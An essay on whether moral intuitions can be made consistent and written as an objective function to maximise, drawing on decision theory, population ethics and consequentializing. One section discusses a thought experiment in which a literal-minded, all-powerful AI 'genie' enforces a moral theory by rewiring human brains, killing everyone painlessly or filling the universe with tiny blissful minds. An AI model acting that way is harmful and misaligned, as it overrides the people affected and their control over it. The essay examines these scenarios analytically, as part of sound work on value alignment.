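# Can human moral intuitions be made consistent and written as an objective function?

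## What would it take to turn moral judgments into an objective function?

Moral philosophers start from people's convictions about right and wrong and look for general theories that explain those convictions, extend them to new situations and sometimes correct them. The best-known theory based on maximising something is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Critics have long objected that utilitarianism sometimes recommends acts that nearly everyone finds wrong. Since the 1980s, philosophers and economists have used proofs to argue for a stronger claim. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes these proofs to suggest that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can respect all of people's strong ethical intuitions. Whether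 this is so depends on what an intuition is, what it takes for intuitions to conflict, and what a formal definition has to look like.

### Intuitions, principles and theories

Suppose Ana has promised to help her friend Ben move flat on Saturday. That morning, a food bank calls because it is short of volunteers, and she would do slightly more good there than by helping Ben. Many people who hear this think she should still help Ben. The case adapts one that Bedke uses in *Intuitionism in Ethics* to explain W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that a promise matters in its own right and not just for the good that comes of keeping it.

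The thought that Ana should go to Ben's is a moral intuition, a judgment that something is right, wrong, better or worse that seems true without being inferred from a theory. Bedke compares intuitions to perceptions. Both can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, but both give a person some reason to believe what seems true. People also have intuitions about general claims. Bedke's examples include the claims that having made a promise is a reason to keep it, and that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

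Philosophers disagree about whether an intuition is simply a belief, as David Lewis thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives a good reason to doubt this, since intuitions can persist after people give up the beliefs they supported. Someone who has solved a paradox by rejecting one of its claims often finds that the claim still seems true, much as one of two equal lines can still look longer after you have measured both. So a consistent moral view doesn't have to feel right in every case, because consistency is a requirement on the judgments a person accepts.

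A considered judgment is a moral intuition that survives calm and informed reflection. John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets seven conditions for one. The judge must not suffer for the verdict and must not gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. The judge must look into the facts and hear everyone concerned, must feel certain, must agree with what competent judges decide in similar cases at other times, and must not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles. Ana's view on Saturday morning would probably fail for partiality, because she has four flights of stairs ahead of her and so has a stake in the verdict.

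The demand for a real case is strict, because most of the cases that philosophers bring against theories are hypothetical. Rawls later used a looser test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. He also came to allow considered judgments at every level of generality, from single cases to abstract principles.

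A principle is a general rule that covers more than one case, such as "keep your promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm". A theory is a set of principles plus a way to settle any conflicts between them. Utilitarianism has only one principle, so it has no conflicts to settle. Ross had seven basic duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others), and when they conflict, he relied on judgment rather than a formula. This makes his view hard to refute with a single case, but also hard to write down as a rule that a stranger could apply.

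An adequacy condition is a principle that philosophers use as a test any acceptable theory is supposed to pass. In Ana's case, utilitarianism fails the condition that "no one ought to break a promise for the sake of a slight gain." Promises also illustrate agent-relativity, which causes trouble for maximising. A theory is agent-relative if it gives different people different aims, for instance that each person should keep his or her own promises. On such a theory, Ana should help Ben even if letting him down would somehow get two strangers to keep promises they would otherwise break.

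### Three claims that sound alike

Judgments or principles are consistent when they can all be true together. By this standard, intuitions about two different cases hardly ever contradict each other. In a well-known pair that Bedke offers, it seems permissible to keep five dollars that would have saved a distant child's life, but wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save five dollars on shoe cleaning. Both judgments could be true. They contradict each other only if we add that distance does not matter in itself and that no other difference between the cases matters. Even then, there are several claims we could give up to restore consistency.

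Discussions of whether morality is consistent often run together three claims:

- Two of a person's judgments about cases contradict each other.
- A certain set of general principles cannot all hold.
- Every theory that anyone has proposed so far has a counterexample.

A person can make contradictory moral judgments even if their principles are consistent. Suppose Ana's brother judges on Monday that she had a duty to help Ben, and on Thursday, after an argument with Ben, that she did not. One of those judgments is false, but his principles may be consistent and he may have misapplied them.

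If a set of moral principles is inconsistent, every theory must violate at least one of them, and anyone who finds them all intuitive has general intuitions that cannot all be true. But violating a principle is a fault only if the principle is correct, so the inconsistency doesn't imply that every theory has a counterexample. If one of the principles is mistaken, a theory that rejects it and keeps the others might agree with every considered judgment anyone has. A person who holds inconsistent principles also need not have made contradictory judgments, because the principles may conflict only in cases the person has never thought about.

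The failure of past theories proves nothing about theories that nobody has written down yet. Most people judge, for example, that a surgeon may not secretly kill a healthy visitor for her organs, even to save five patients. That judgment counts only against the form of utilitarianism on which the right act is always the one that maximises welfare, and against that theory's near relatives. Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book shaped the modern study of population ethics, found no theory of the subject that satisfied him, but he still hoped that someone would discover a good one, which he called Theory X. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, treats that as a hope one could reasonably have kept if failed theories were the only evidence. The hope became harder to defend after a series of proofs showed that certain attractive principles cannot all hold.

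### From a ranking to numbers

An objective function assigns a number to each outcome or act, with higher numbers for better options. Eckersley treats the utility functions of economists and the reward functions of machine learning as equivalents. The numbers usually come from an ordering, which ranks options by the relation "at least as good as". Option A is better than option B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A.

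An ordering is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. It is complete if it ranks every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states both conditions for a person's preferences, but the mathematics is the same when options are ranked by how morally good they are.

Suppose Ana has a third option, so she can help Ben (A), work at the food bank (B), or visit an old teacher in hospital (C). She judges that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that A is better than C. We can give each option a number by counting how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1.

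The same recipe works for any finite list if the ordering is complete and transitive. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is better than x. In that case, y's count includes everything in x's count plus y itself, so it is higher.

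Now suppose Ana judges the pairs one at a time and notices a different consideration each time. A promise outweighs a slightly greater good, so A is better than B. Feeding forty households outweighs cheering up one man, so B is better than C. But Ben has two brothers who can carry boxes and the teacher has no other visitors, so C is better than A. No objective function u can represent all three judgments, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

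Philosophers dispute whether a cycle like that is always a mistake. The money pump is one argument that it is. Suppose Ana starts with plan C. She prefers B, so she swaps, and then swaps B for A because she prefers A. But she prefers C to A by enough to pay a dollar for the change, so she ends up with C again and a dollar less. John Broome argues more directly that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin disagrees. If speed matters most when you compare one pair of cars, safety for a second pair and beauty for a third, he sees no reason why the results should be transitive. Broome replies that the value of a fully described option should not depend on what you compare it with. That seems right in Ana's case, since Ben had two brothers all along and she forgot them when she compared his move with the food bank.

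Completeness is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty, and a sensible person might decline to rank these. What remains is a partial ordering, a transitive ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. A single objective function cannot represent the gap, because of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal, so it fills the gap with a comparison nobody made. (With infinitely many options there is a further difficulty, as some complete and transitive orderings have no numerical representation at all.)

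### What the numbers mean

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only Ana's ranking, so 100, 2 and 1 would have worked just as well. Any numbers in the same order will do when she knows what each act will lead to, but not when the outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the top option is numbered 10 instead of 5, the ranking of the options stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better.

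Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to fix the distances between options by asking about gambles. Say that Ana's car is unreliable. If it starts, she can get to Ben's (A). If it does not, the only place within walking distance is the hospital (C). The food bank will send a lift, so B is certain. How likely must the car be to start before setting out for Ben's is exactly as good as accepting the lift? If her answer is three quarters, then on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1 the gamble is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾, and so B is worth ¾ too. Had she answered one in ten, B would be barely better than C. (The example assumes that a breakdown does not change how good or bad it is to end up at the hospital.)

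Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles fits such a scale, with each gamble worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes, if and only if it meets four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
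- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and any third option is at least as good as the gamble that puts B in A's place at the same odds.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ana could use 1, 4 and 5 in place of 0, ¾ and 1, but B must stay three quarters of the way up.

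Some people reject continuity or independence on moral or practical grounds. Continuity rules out many rankings with lexical priority, in which any gain in one value outweighs every possible gain in another. Someone who gives staying alive lexical priority over money would refuse even a tiny risk of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who claim to have this priority would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. That is a fair point about their behavior, but they could still say they ought to be more careful.

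The French economist Maurice Allais raised the problem with independence. Suppose a bag holds 100 tickets and you draw one. One option pays $2,400 whatever you draw. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure money. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. If u is the utility of a prize and winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the sure money requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the switch requires it to be smaller. Many people who see this conflict still don't want to change either answer.

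The axioms fix a scale for each person separately, but they do not provide the comparison between people that utilitarians need. Two people can rank the same options and gambles identically even if one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. Adding up welfare across people requires also assuming that a unit on one person's scale equals a unit on another's.

### Impossibility theorems

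An impossibility theorem is a proof that no theory satisfies every adequacy condition on a given list. Ana's cycle can serve as a small example if her three verdicts are treated as conditions: keeping a promise is better than doing a slightly greater good; feeding many people is better than comforting one; and comforting someone who has nobody else is better than doing a favour that others could do. All three conditions apply to her options on Saturday, so no transitive ordering of those options can satisfy them together. If any one condition is dropped, a transitive ordering can satisfy the other two.

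The theorems that have drawn the most attention concern population axiology, the ordering of populations that may differ in size and in their members' welfare. As Eckersley describes them, many resemble Ana's cycle because their conditions require each of a series of possible worlds to be better than the next, and the last to be better than the first. They are harder to dismiss than her case because everyone's welfare in each world is specified, so no overlooked fact, like the brothers in Ana's, can explain the result.

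One response is to reject a condition. Perhaps feeding many people is not always better than comforting one, and the principle sounded right only because people had the wrong examples in mind. Moral philosophers often respond this way, but it means giving up the intuition that supported the condition. Greaves writes that choosing a population axiology is apparently a choice of "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

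Others keep most or all of the conditions and reject an assumption about the ordering. They may let it leave some pairs unranked, as Eckersley prefers for high-stakes decisions, or give up transitivity, as Temkin does. They may also hold that whether A is better than B can depend on whether C is available. These moves preserve intuitions about cases by giving up intuitions about how "better" works, and anyone who feels sure that "better" is transitive will not find that worthwhile.

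One could also doubt the intuitions themselves. Greaves reports attempts to explain particular intuitions about large populations as products of bias. The theorems fall well short of establishing the more sweeping conclusion that moral intuitions are poor evidence in general, because a proof that several claims cannot all be true leaves open that only one of them is false.

Can a person make her moral judgments consistent without throwing out ones she has good reason to keep? If she can, is there a function she could maximise that would reproduce those judgments? A function that gives every act the number 7 meets the definition of an objective function, but it fits nobody's judgments, because it makes helping Ben exactly as good as robbing him. Ross's seven duties may well be consistent, but they don't rank Ana's options, so she has nothing to maximise until somebody supplies a ranking.

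## Can every consistent moral theory be written as something to maximise?

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as the outcome of every alternative. A consequentialist can agree that Ana should keep her promise to Ben by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome of going to the food bank, and as bad enough to outweigh the extra good she would do there. Philosophers call this consequentializing.

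In 1993, James Dreier described how to do this by counting whatever features of an act a theory treats as morally relevant among the act's consequences. This requires a broad definition of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* takes an act's outcome to be everything that would be the case if someone performed it, so the outcome of a robbery includes the robbery. A theory that requires people to obey the Ten Commandments then becomes a ranking that puts outcomes in which the agent obeys them above outcomes in which he doesn't. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that every plausible theory has a counterpart of this kind, and Jennie Louise came close to the same claim in 2004.

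### Whose killings, and when

Suppose a villain has set a trolley rolling toward two people, and Dan can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push. The obvious way to turn this judgment into a ranking, preferring outcomes with fewer killings, would instead require Dan to push, because there is one killing if he pushes and two if he doesn't.

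The ranking needs to count Dan's own killings as worse than the villain's. If each death counts −1 and each killing by Dan counts a further −10, pushing scores −1 − 10 = −11 and refraining scores −2, so Dan should refrain. The villain needs a different function, in which the further −10 applies to his own killings. A ranking that depends in this way on who is acting is called agent-relative. The economist Amartya Sen defended such rankings in the early 1980s.

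Now suppose that Dan set the trolley rolling. Muñoz (2020) gives a similar case, with five people on the track, in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*. Pushing the stranger would reduce the number of people Dan kills. It still scores −11, but refraining now scores −2 − 20 = −22, so the agent-relative function ranks pushing higher. Yet pushing still seems wrong. For the function to rank refraining higher, the −10 must apply only to killings that Dan commits by what he does at the moment of choice. He started the trolley earlier, so refraining scores −2 again. The function now depends on the time as well as on the person.

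Some philosophers think this relativity is avoidable. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that a theory can forbid certain acts without giving different people different aims. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that bans like Dan's are logically compatible with values that are the same for everyone.

### Brown's three conditions

Does the recipe always work? Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats a moral theory as a list of verdicts. For each person and each finite set of possible worlds that the person could bring about, the theory picks out the permissible ones. The theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete and transitive ordering of worlds fits the whole list, so that in every choice the permissible worlds are those at least as good as all the others available. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and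 only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same options are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

Maximising requires dominance. If x is permissible and y is not, x must be better than y, and it stays better whatever other options are available. To prove that dominance is also sufficient, Brown builds the ordering from pairs, counting x as at least as good as y whenever x is permissible in a choice between the two.

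The hard part is showing that this ordering is transitive. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C. Then A is wrong when C is the only alternative, so by dominance it is wrong whenever C is available. When all three are available, B cannot be permissible. If it were, A would be wrong beside a permissible B, and dominance would make A wrong when B is the only alternative, which it isn't. The same reasoning then rules out C. No option is permissible, so the theory has a dilemma.

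For each condition, Brown names a familiar kind of theory that breaks it. Dan's ban on killing breaks agent neutrality. If Dan and the villain each had to choose between a world where Dan kills someone and a world where the villain does, each would have to choose the world where the other man kills. A theory that absolutely forbids violating any right allows dilemmas if rights can conflict. Martin Peterson has suggested representing dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, where every option ranks below another, but no objective function can represent a cycle.

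Dominance fails if a theory only requires people to do well enough. On one such theory, an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the highest welfare available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 100 is permissible and the 80 is wrong. If a 60 replaces the 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the 80 becomes permissible, even though the 100 is still available.

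Violating agent neutrality does the least damage to the idea of an objective function. Brown considers letting goodness vary from person to person, but objects that if one such ranking fits a theory, many do, because nobody's choices determine how an outcome for Dan compares with an outcome for the villain. This is a problem for Brown because he is looking for a single good that everyone ought to maximise, but it matters much less if we only want a function for Dan, since he never has to choose between being himself and being the villain.

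### Saving one child when you could save two

Dominance is easier to test in two pieces, which go by the names Sen gave them:

- Alpha: if an option is permissible in a large set, it is permissible in any smaller set that contains it.
- Beta: if two options are both permissible in a small set, then in any larger set that includes it, either both are permissible or neither is.

Choosing the tallest person satisfies both alpha and beta. If the tallest person in France lives in Lyon, she is also the tallest person in Lyon, as alpha requires. If two people tie for tallest in Lyon and one of them is the tallest in France, so is the other, as beta requires. For finite sets in which something is always permissible, alpha and beta together are equivalent to dominance. So one person's permissible choices come from a complete and transitive ordering exactly when they satisfy alpha and beta.

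In 2017 Joe Horton published a case that seems to count against beta. In the version given in Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing both arms is an enormous sacrifice. Saving only one seems wrong, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But if you could not save both, it would be permissible to save one or to save neither.

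These verdicts satisfy alpha, since removing options never makes a permissible option wrong. They violate beta because saving neither and saving one are both permissible when they are the only options, but saving one becomes wrong once you can save both, while saving neither stays permissible. An objective function u would need u(neither) = u(one) for the two-way choice and u(neither) = u(both) for the three-way choice. Then u(one) would equal u(both), but u(both) must be higher if saving only one is wrong when you can save both.

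One repair is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that saving one child when you could have saved both counts as a different outcome from saving one when that was the most you could do. Only the first involves a needless death. If we score that outcome −1 and every other outcome 0, maximising the score gives all the right verdicts.

This can go too far. With three options, a theory must give verdicts on three pairs and on the full set. Each pair allows three verdicts (one option, the other, or both) and the full set allows seven, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible theories without dilemmas. Only 13 fit a complete and transitive ordering. If we label every outcome with the set it came from, all 189 fit, including many that nobody would want, and the verdicts on the pairs no longer help predict the verdict on the full set. Counting the needless death is a more modest change, because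 people cared about needless deaths before anyone tried to write down a function.

Even the modest repair has an awkward result, because an objective function always ranks a permissible option above a wrong one in the same set. It ranks saving neither child (0) above saving only one (−1), so someone determined not to save both would do better, by that function, to let both die. In a harsher case from Pummer, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or a second button that saves the same hundred and another child's foot, and either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. It seems permissible to press neither button and wrong to press the first, but it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that he must let the hundred die. Pummer therefore adds conditional permissions, under which you may save just one child if you are not going to save both.

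Horton gives up the verdict that you may do nothing if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child. He thinks you ought then to save both. That restores consistency, but it excuses an unwilling person from a sacrifice that a willing person has to make.

Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, keeps all the verdicts by giving each option two numbers. One measures the reasons for choosing it. The other measures prerogatives, such as your prerogative to keep your arms, which can justify an option without counting in its favour. An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative are stronger than its own reasons and prerogatives combined.

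| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The reasons for saving both (10) beat the combined score for saving one (5), but not the combined score for saving neither (11). If saving both is impossible, neither of the remaining options beats the other. A partial ordering would also give these verdicts if it ranked saving both above saving one, left saving neither unranked against either, and made an option wrong only when a better one was available. So Horton's verdicts are consistent and can be stated precisely, but we cannot get them by maximising one number unless we redescribe the outcomes.

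### Lexical priority

Dan's −10 doesn't rule out pushing in every case. With twelve people on the track, refraining scores −12 and pushing scores −11, so he has to push. Some people will welcome that, but an absolute ban would need a penalty larger than any finite number. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes a version in which each person gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this makes one lie exactly as bad as two, and a lie that does some good as bad as one that does none.

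Dreier suggested giving such bans lexical priority, so that we compare lies first and look at anything else only to break a tie. A single number can sometimes still represent this ranking. Let n be the number of lies Ana tells and h the hours of happiness in the outcome, and score the outcome at −n + h/(1 + h). The fraction never reaches 1, so no amount of happiness makes up for one more lie.

The trick fails when the value that comes first varies continuously, as the French economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. Suppose we rank outcomes by how long people spend in pain, using happiness only to break ties, and some function u represents this ranking. For each length of pain, take two outcomes with exactly that much pain, one with an hour of happiness and one with none. The happier one gets a higher number, so some fraction of whole numbers lies between the two. The gaps for different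 lengths of pain cannot overlap, because both outcomes with less pain rank above both outcomes with more. So every length of pain would have its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers can't be put in a numbered list, as the fractions can, so there are more lengths of pain than fractions and u cannot exist.

The ranking is still clear. We can write each outcome as a pair of numbers, pain and happiness, and compare pain first, as a dictionary compares first letters. To choose from a finite list, we keep only the outcomes with the least pain and choose the happiest of those. If we measure pain only to the nearest second, the formula for lies works again. Debreu's result limits what objective functions can represent, but it does little to show that lexical moral views are confused or hard to apply.

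### Could there be a function that nobody can write down?

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could replace a virtuous person's judgment. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would give the wrong answer in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that morality does not depend on principles at all. He argues that the same fact can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. If you borrowed a book from a man, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. Similarly, if Ben turns out to be moving stolen furniture, Ana's promise may give her no reason to help.

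Neither view rules out an objective function in the mathematical sense. If a virtuous person's verdicts satisfied alpha and beta over a finite range of options, both an ordering and a function would fit them. Over an infinite range of cases, though, the function might be an endless table with no shorter description. By Cantor's reasoning again, we could put every finite text in a numbered list, but not every way of answering yes or no to an infinite series of cases, so most of those ways have no finite description.

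Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if right acts had nothing in common. This objection seems strong against the idea that morality has no pattern at all. It is weaker against McDowell, since a trained person might follow a pattern that nobody can state briefly enough to be useful. Human brains are finite, so a finite description of how a person reaches her verdicts presumably exists, but it might be about as long as a description of the person.

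### Can anyone define killing?

Caspar Oesterheld raises a different objection in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering about which ethical system people should build into intelligent machines. He argues that non-consequentialists rely on distinctions that cannot be formalised coherently for every kind of agent: those between direct and indirect consequences, between causing a harm and failing to prevent it, and between intending a result and only foreseeing it. He points out that nobody thinks it is wrong in itself to raise an arm and bend a finger. People object when the hand holds a gun and someone is standing in front of it, so even opponents of consequentialism identify killing by its consequences. He also suspects that people agree on "do not kill" partly because it leaves so much open to interpretation.

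The functions above partly resolve this, because applying them takes only arithmetic once we know which outcomes contain a killing by Dan. But someone has to count the killings first, and Oesterheld doubts that anyone can say in general what to count.

Muñoz gives a rough account of the difference between killing and letting die in his paper on consequentializing. Pushing the stranger is killing because he was under no threat until Dan arrived, whereas the trolley was already heading for the people on the track. We could make this precise by saying that Dan kills someone if they die because of what he does and would have lived had he never been there. But this test gives doubtful results. A lifeguard who throws a drowning man a rope and then cuts it merely lets him die by this test, because he would have drowned without her, but many people would say that she killed him.

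That supports Oesterheld's suspicion about agreement more than his claim about formalisation. We can write down precise versions of the distinction, but each one seems to get some cases wrong. Utilitarians face a similar problem. Oesterheld favours satisfying preferences, and he accepts that someone still has to define what an object's preferences are. He thinks preferences come in degrees, so even bacteria have weak ones, and that definition seems unlikely to win universal agreement either.

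### Explaining a theory or restating it

Dreier thinks that when a function matches a theory's verdicts in every case, the theory and its maximising counterpart say the same thing, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If so, the match is no evidence that morality is really about maximising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the translation also works in reverse. If we start with the view, associated with Kant, that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, and add that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximises welfare, we get all of utilitarianism's verdicts in Kantian language.

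W. D. Ross thought that consequentializing gets the order of explanation backwards. He argued that if a broken promise makes an outcome worse, it does so because breaking promises is wrong. Portmore replies that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others, and that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. On this account, Dan should prefer the outcome in which he doesn't kill, and that is why he must not push. Christopher Howard finds this self-indulgent, because the reason not to push comes from the stranger and has little to do with keeping Dan innocent. Defenders answer that Dan's preference can itself be based on the respect he owes the stranger.

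Muñoz thinks consequentializers undermine their own motive. They are drawn to the idea that producing the best outcome can never be wrong, but he argues that this is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. On that view, it is hard to see why pushing one man should be worse than letting several die, when pushing him has better effects. Anyone who says that killing is bad in itself, whatever its effects, has given up the view of action that made maximising attractive. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, argues that the recipe fails even for standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Either the ranking leaves out something those theories treat as relevant, and so gives different verdicts, or it includes everything they treat as relevant and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

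A ranking that explains nothing may still be useful. Seth Lazar does not consider his own theory consequentialist, but he consequentializes it so that he can apply decision theory to choices made with imperfect information. An ordering is not enough for this, because he also has to know how much worse one wrong is than another. Dan's original verdict doesn't settle the size of the penalty in his function, since with two people on the track, any penalty above 1 would have kept him from pushing. To choose a better figure than 10, someone would first have to decide how many lives, if any, would justify the push.

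## Why do moral theories clash with common judgments once they are made precise and maximised?

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine handing a finished moral theory, with every weight and penalty settled, to a genie. The genie says it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent theory that anyone states. It has nearly unlimited power, so it will find methods that no human would expect, and it takes every instruction literally. The genie stands for a machine far more capable than people, but the argument is about the theories it might receive.

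### What the genie would do

A hedonistic utilitarian would tell the genie to maximise pleasure. The most efficient way might be to turn all available matter into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience in an endless loop. Most people would think a universe without friendship or discovery had lost nearly everything worth having. Muehlhauser and Helm add that the result depends on how the instruction defines pleasure. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. Under that definition, the genie could keep humans alive and apply the gloss at full strength while they lay motionless on the ground. If pleasure means any reward signal, the genie could make trillions of tiny minds, each with a reward number held at its maximum.

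Painlessly killing everyone would quickly satisfy an instruction to minimise human suffering, but it conflicts with the common judgment that it is wrong to kill people who are glad to be alive.

Maximising the satisfaction of people's desires also clashes with common judgments. One person's desires often conflict with each other and with other people's. The genie could rewire human brains so that people wanted only to lie quietly on the ground, instead of building a world to suit everybody. Everyone would then get what they wanted, yet most of us think this would wrong the people whose desires it replaced.

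Rules have different problems. "Never harm a human" cannot be obeyed when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. A longer list of rules may contain conflicts or gaps. Someone also has to define harm, and if harm means pain, the genie can again obey by adjusting brains. Even a sensible rule can go wrong without exceptions. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, a strict rule against breaking promises forbids you to stop on the way to save the victim of a car crash.

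Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every theory would turn out badly. They name thirteen that they have not tested, including Ross's duties, and invite readers to try them. So their argument is inductive: the theories they tried give terrible results, and other theories probably would too. The sample is small and lopsided, since three of the four instructions name a single thing to maximise or minimise. The failure of pleasure as the only goal is weak evidence about a theory with seven goals. (They also cite psychological evidence that human values are complex, and they have some hope for the values people would hold after ideal reflection.)

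### Where the clash comes from

The instruction leads to painless killing because it counts suffering as bad but counts nothing as good, so an empty world gets a perfect score. People who object think that suffering is bad and that life can be good. These views are consistent, and a theory could include both.

The minds that hold a number at its maximum result from using a crude proxy for pleasure. A hedonist can object that a number in a circuit isn't what anyone meant by pleasure. A better definition would fix this. It may be very hard to find, but that doesn't make judgments about pleasure inconsistent.

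A moral theory can rank ordinary options correctly and still fail on extreme ones. Suppose the value of a life equals the lower of its scores for pleasure and friendship. A town council comparing plans that score 4 for both, 5 for both and 6 for both could rank them by pleasure alone and never make a mistake. But if it then considered a plan with 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for friendship, the same method would rank that plan first, although its value is 0. Our intuitions may also be wrong about extreme cases, because nobody has experience of judging, for example, a universe full of tiny blissful minds. A hedonist could say that we recoil from such a universe because we cannot imagine how good it would feel.

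A real conflict between values would remain even if a theory could include any value and define every word perfectly. Suppose someone believes that we must never harm an innocent person and also that we must never let one come to harm. If the only way to save one innocent person is to injure another, no theory can respect both principles. Only clashes of this kind bear on whether moral judgments are consistent.

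### Does precision force us to give up intuitions?

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from the fact that people interpret the same informal principle differently. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld goes further and concludes that the need for formality "forces us to discard many intuitions". He suspects that "do not kill" escapes rejection because each reader interprets it to fit their own moral judgments, and the same suspicion applies to any vague rule.

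Ana and her brother both accept the rule "keep your promises unless breaking one would prevent serious harm". She assumes that a broken wrist is serious, and he thinks that only death or lasting injury counts. Once someone writes down a definition of "serious", at least one of them has to change a verdict or reject the rule. Their agreement was partly an illusion, as Oesterheld says, but each person's own judgments may still be fully consistent.

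Oesterheld tests how much of ethics can be formalised by describing the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change step by step under a fixed rule. No cell is labelled "person" or "promise". He finds that many intuitions are very difficult, if not impossible, to state precisely in these terms, and he thinks this helps in choosing an ethical theory. But the difficulty of defining an intuition this way seems a doubtful guide to whether it is true. Money exists, though it would also be very hard to define cell by cell. Someone who has to build an objective function may need to drop an intuition she cannot define, but she may still think it is correct.

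What he keeps is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. For each object at each moment, he asks how probable it is, given the object's structure, that it has a particular goal. The object's welfare is

U = Σ P(goal | object) × (how well the world's history fulfils that goal),

where the sum covers every possible goal. The theory then adds up the welfare of every object at every moment.

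### "Nobody wants that"

Critics of a precise theory often say that applying it strictly would lead to a terrible result that nobody wants. Oesterheld replies that if nobody wants the result, a preference utilitarian machine won't bring it about. If people don't want a machine to kill one patient for organs that would save several others, their wishes count against the killing. He accepts that stronger preferences, or those of other people and animals, may outweigh such wishes. This is a good reply when everyone agrees, but people disagree about most hard cases.

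When we add up people's preferences, the result depends on the scale we use for each person. Suppose sixty residents want a concert in the park and forty want quiet. If each concert-goer's preference has strength 1 and each objector's has strength 2, quiet wins by 80 to 60. If we double the scale for the concert-goers, the concert wins by 120 to 80, although nobody's preferences have changed. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem but sets it aside, so someone still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

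Manufactured preferences cause trouble even when everyone opposes them beforehand. Suppose people left alone score 5 a day each, and people whom the genie has rewired to love lying on the ground score 10. Each person's horror at the prospect of being rewired subtracts 1,000, once. After more than 200 days, the extra contentment outweighs the horror. The rewired people's satisfaction counts because Oesterheld's sum includes every agent that ever exists. Counting only the preferences people have now would avoid this, but it would also exclude the preferences of children not yet born.

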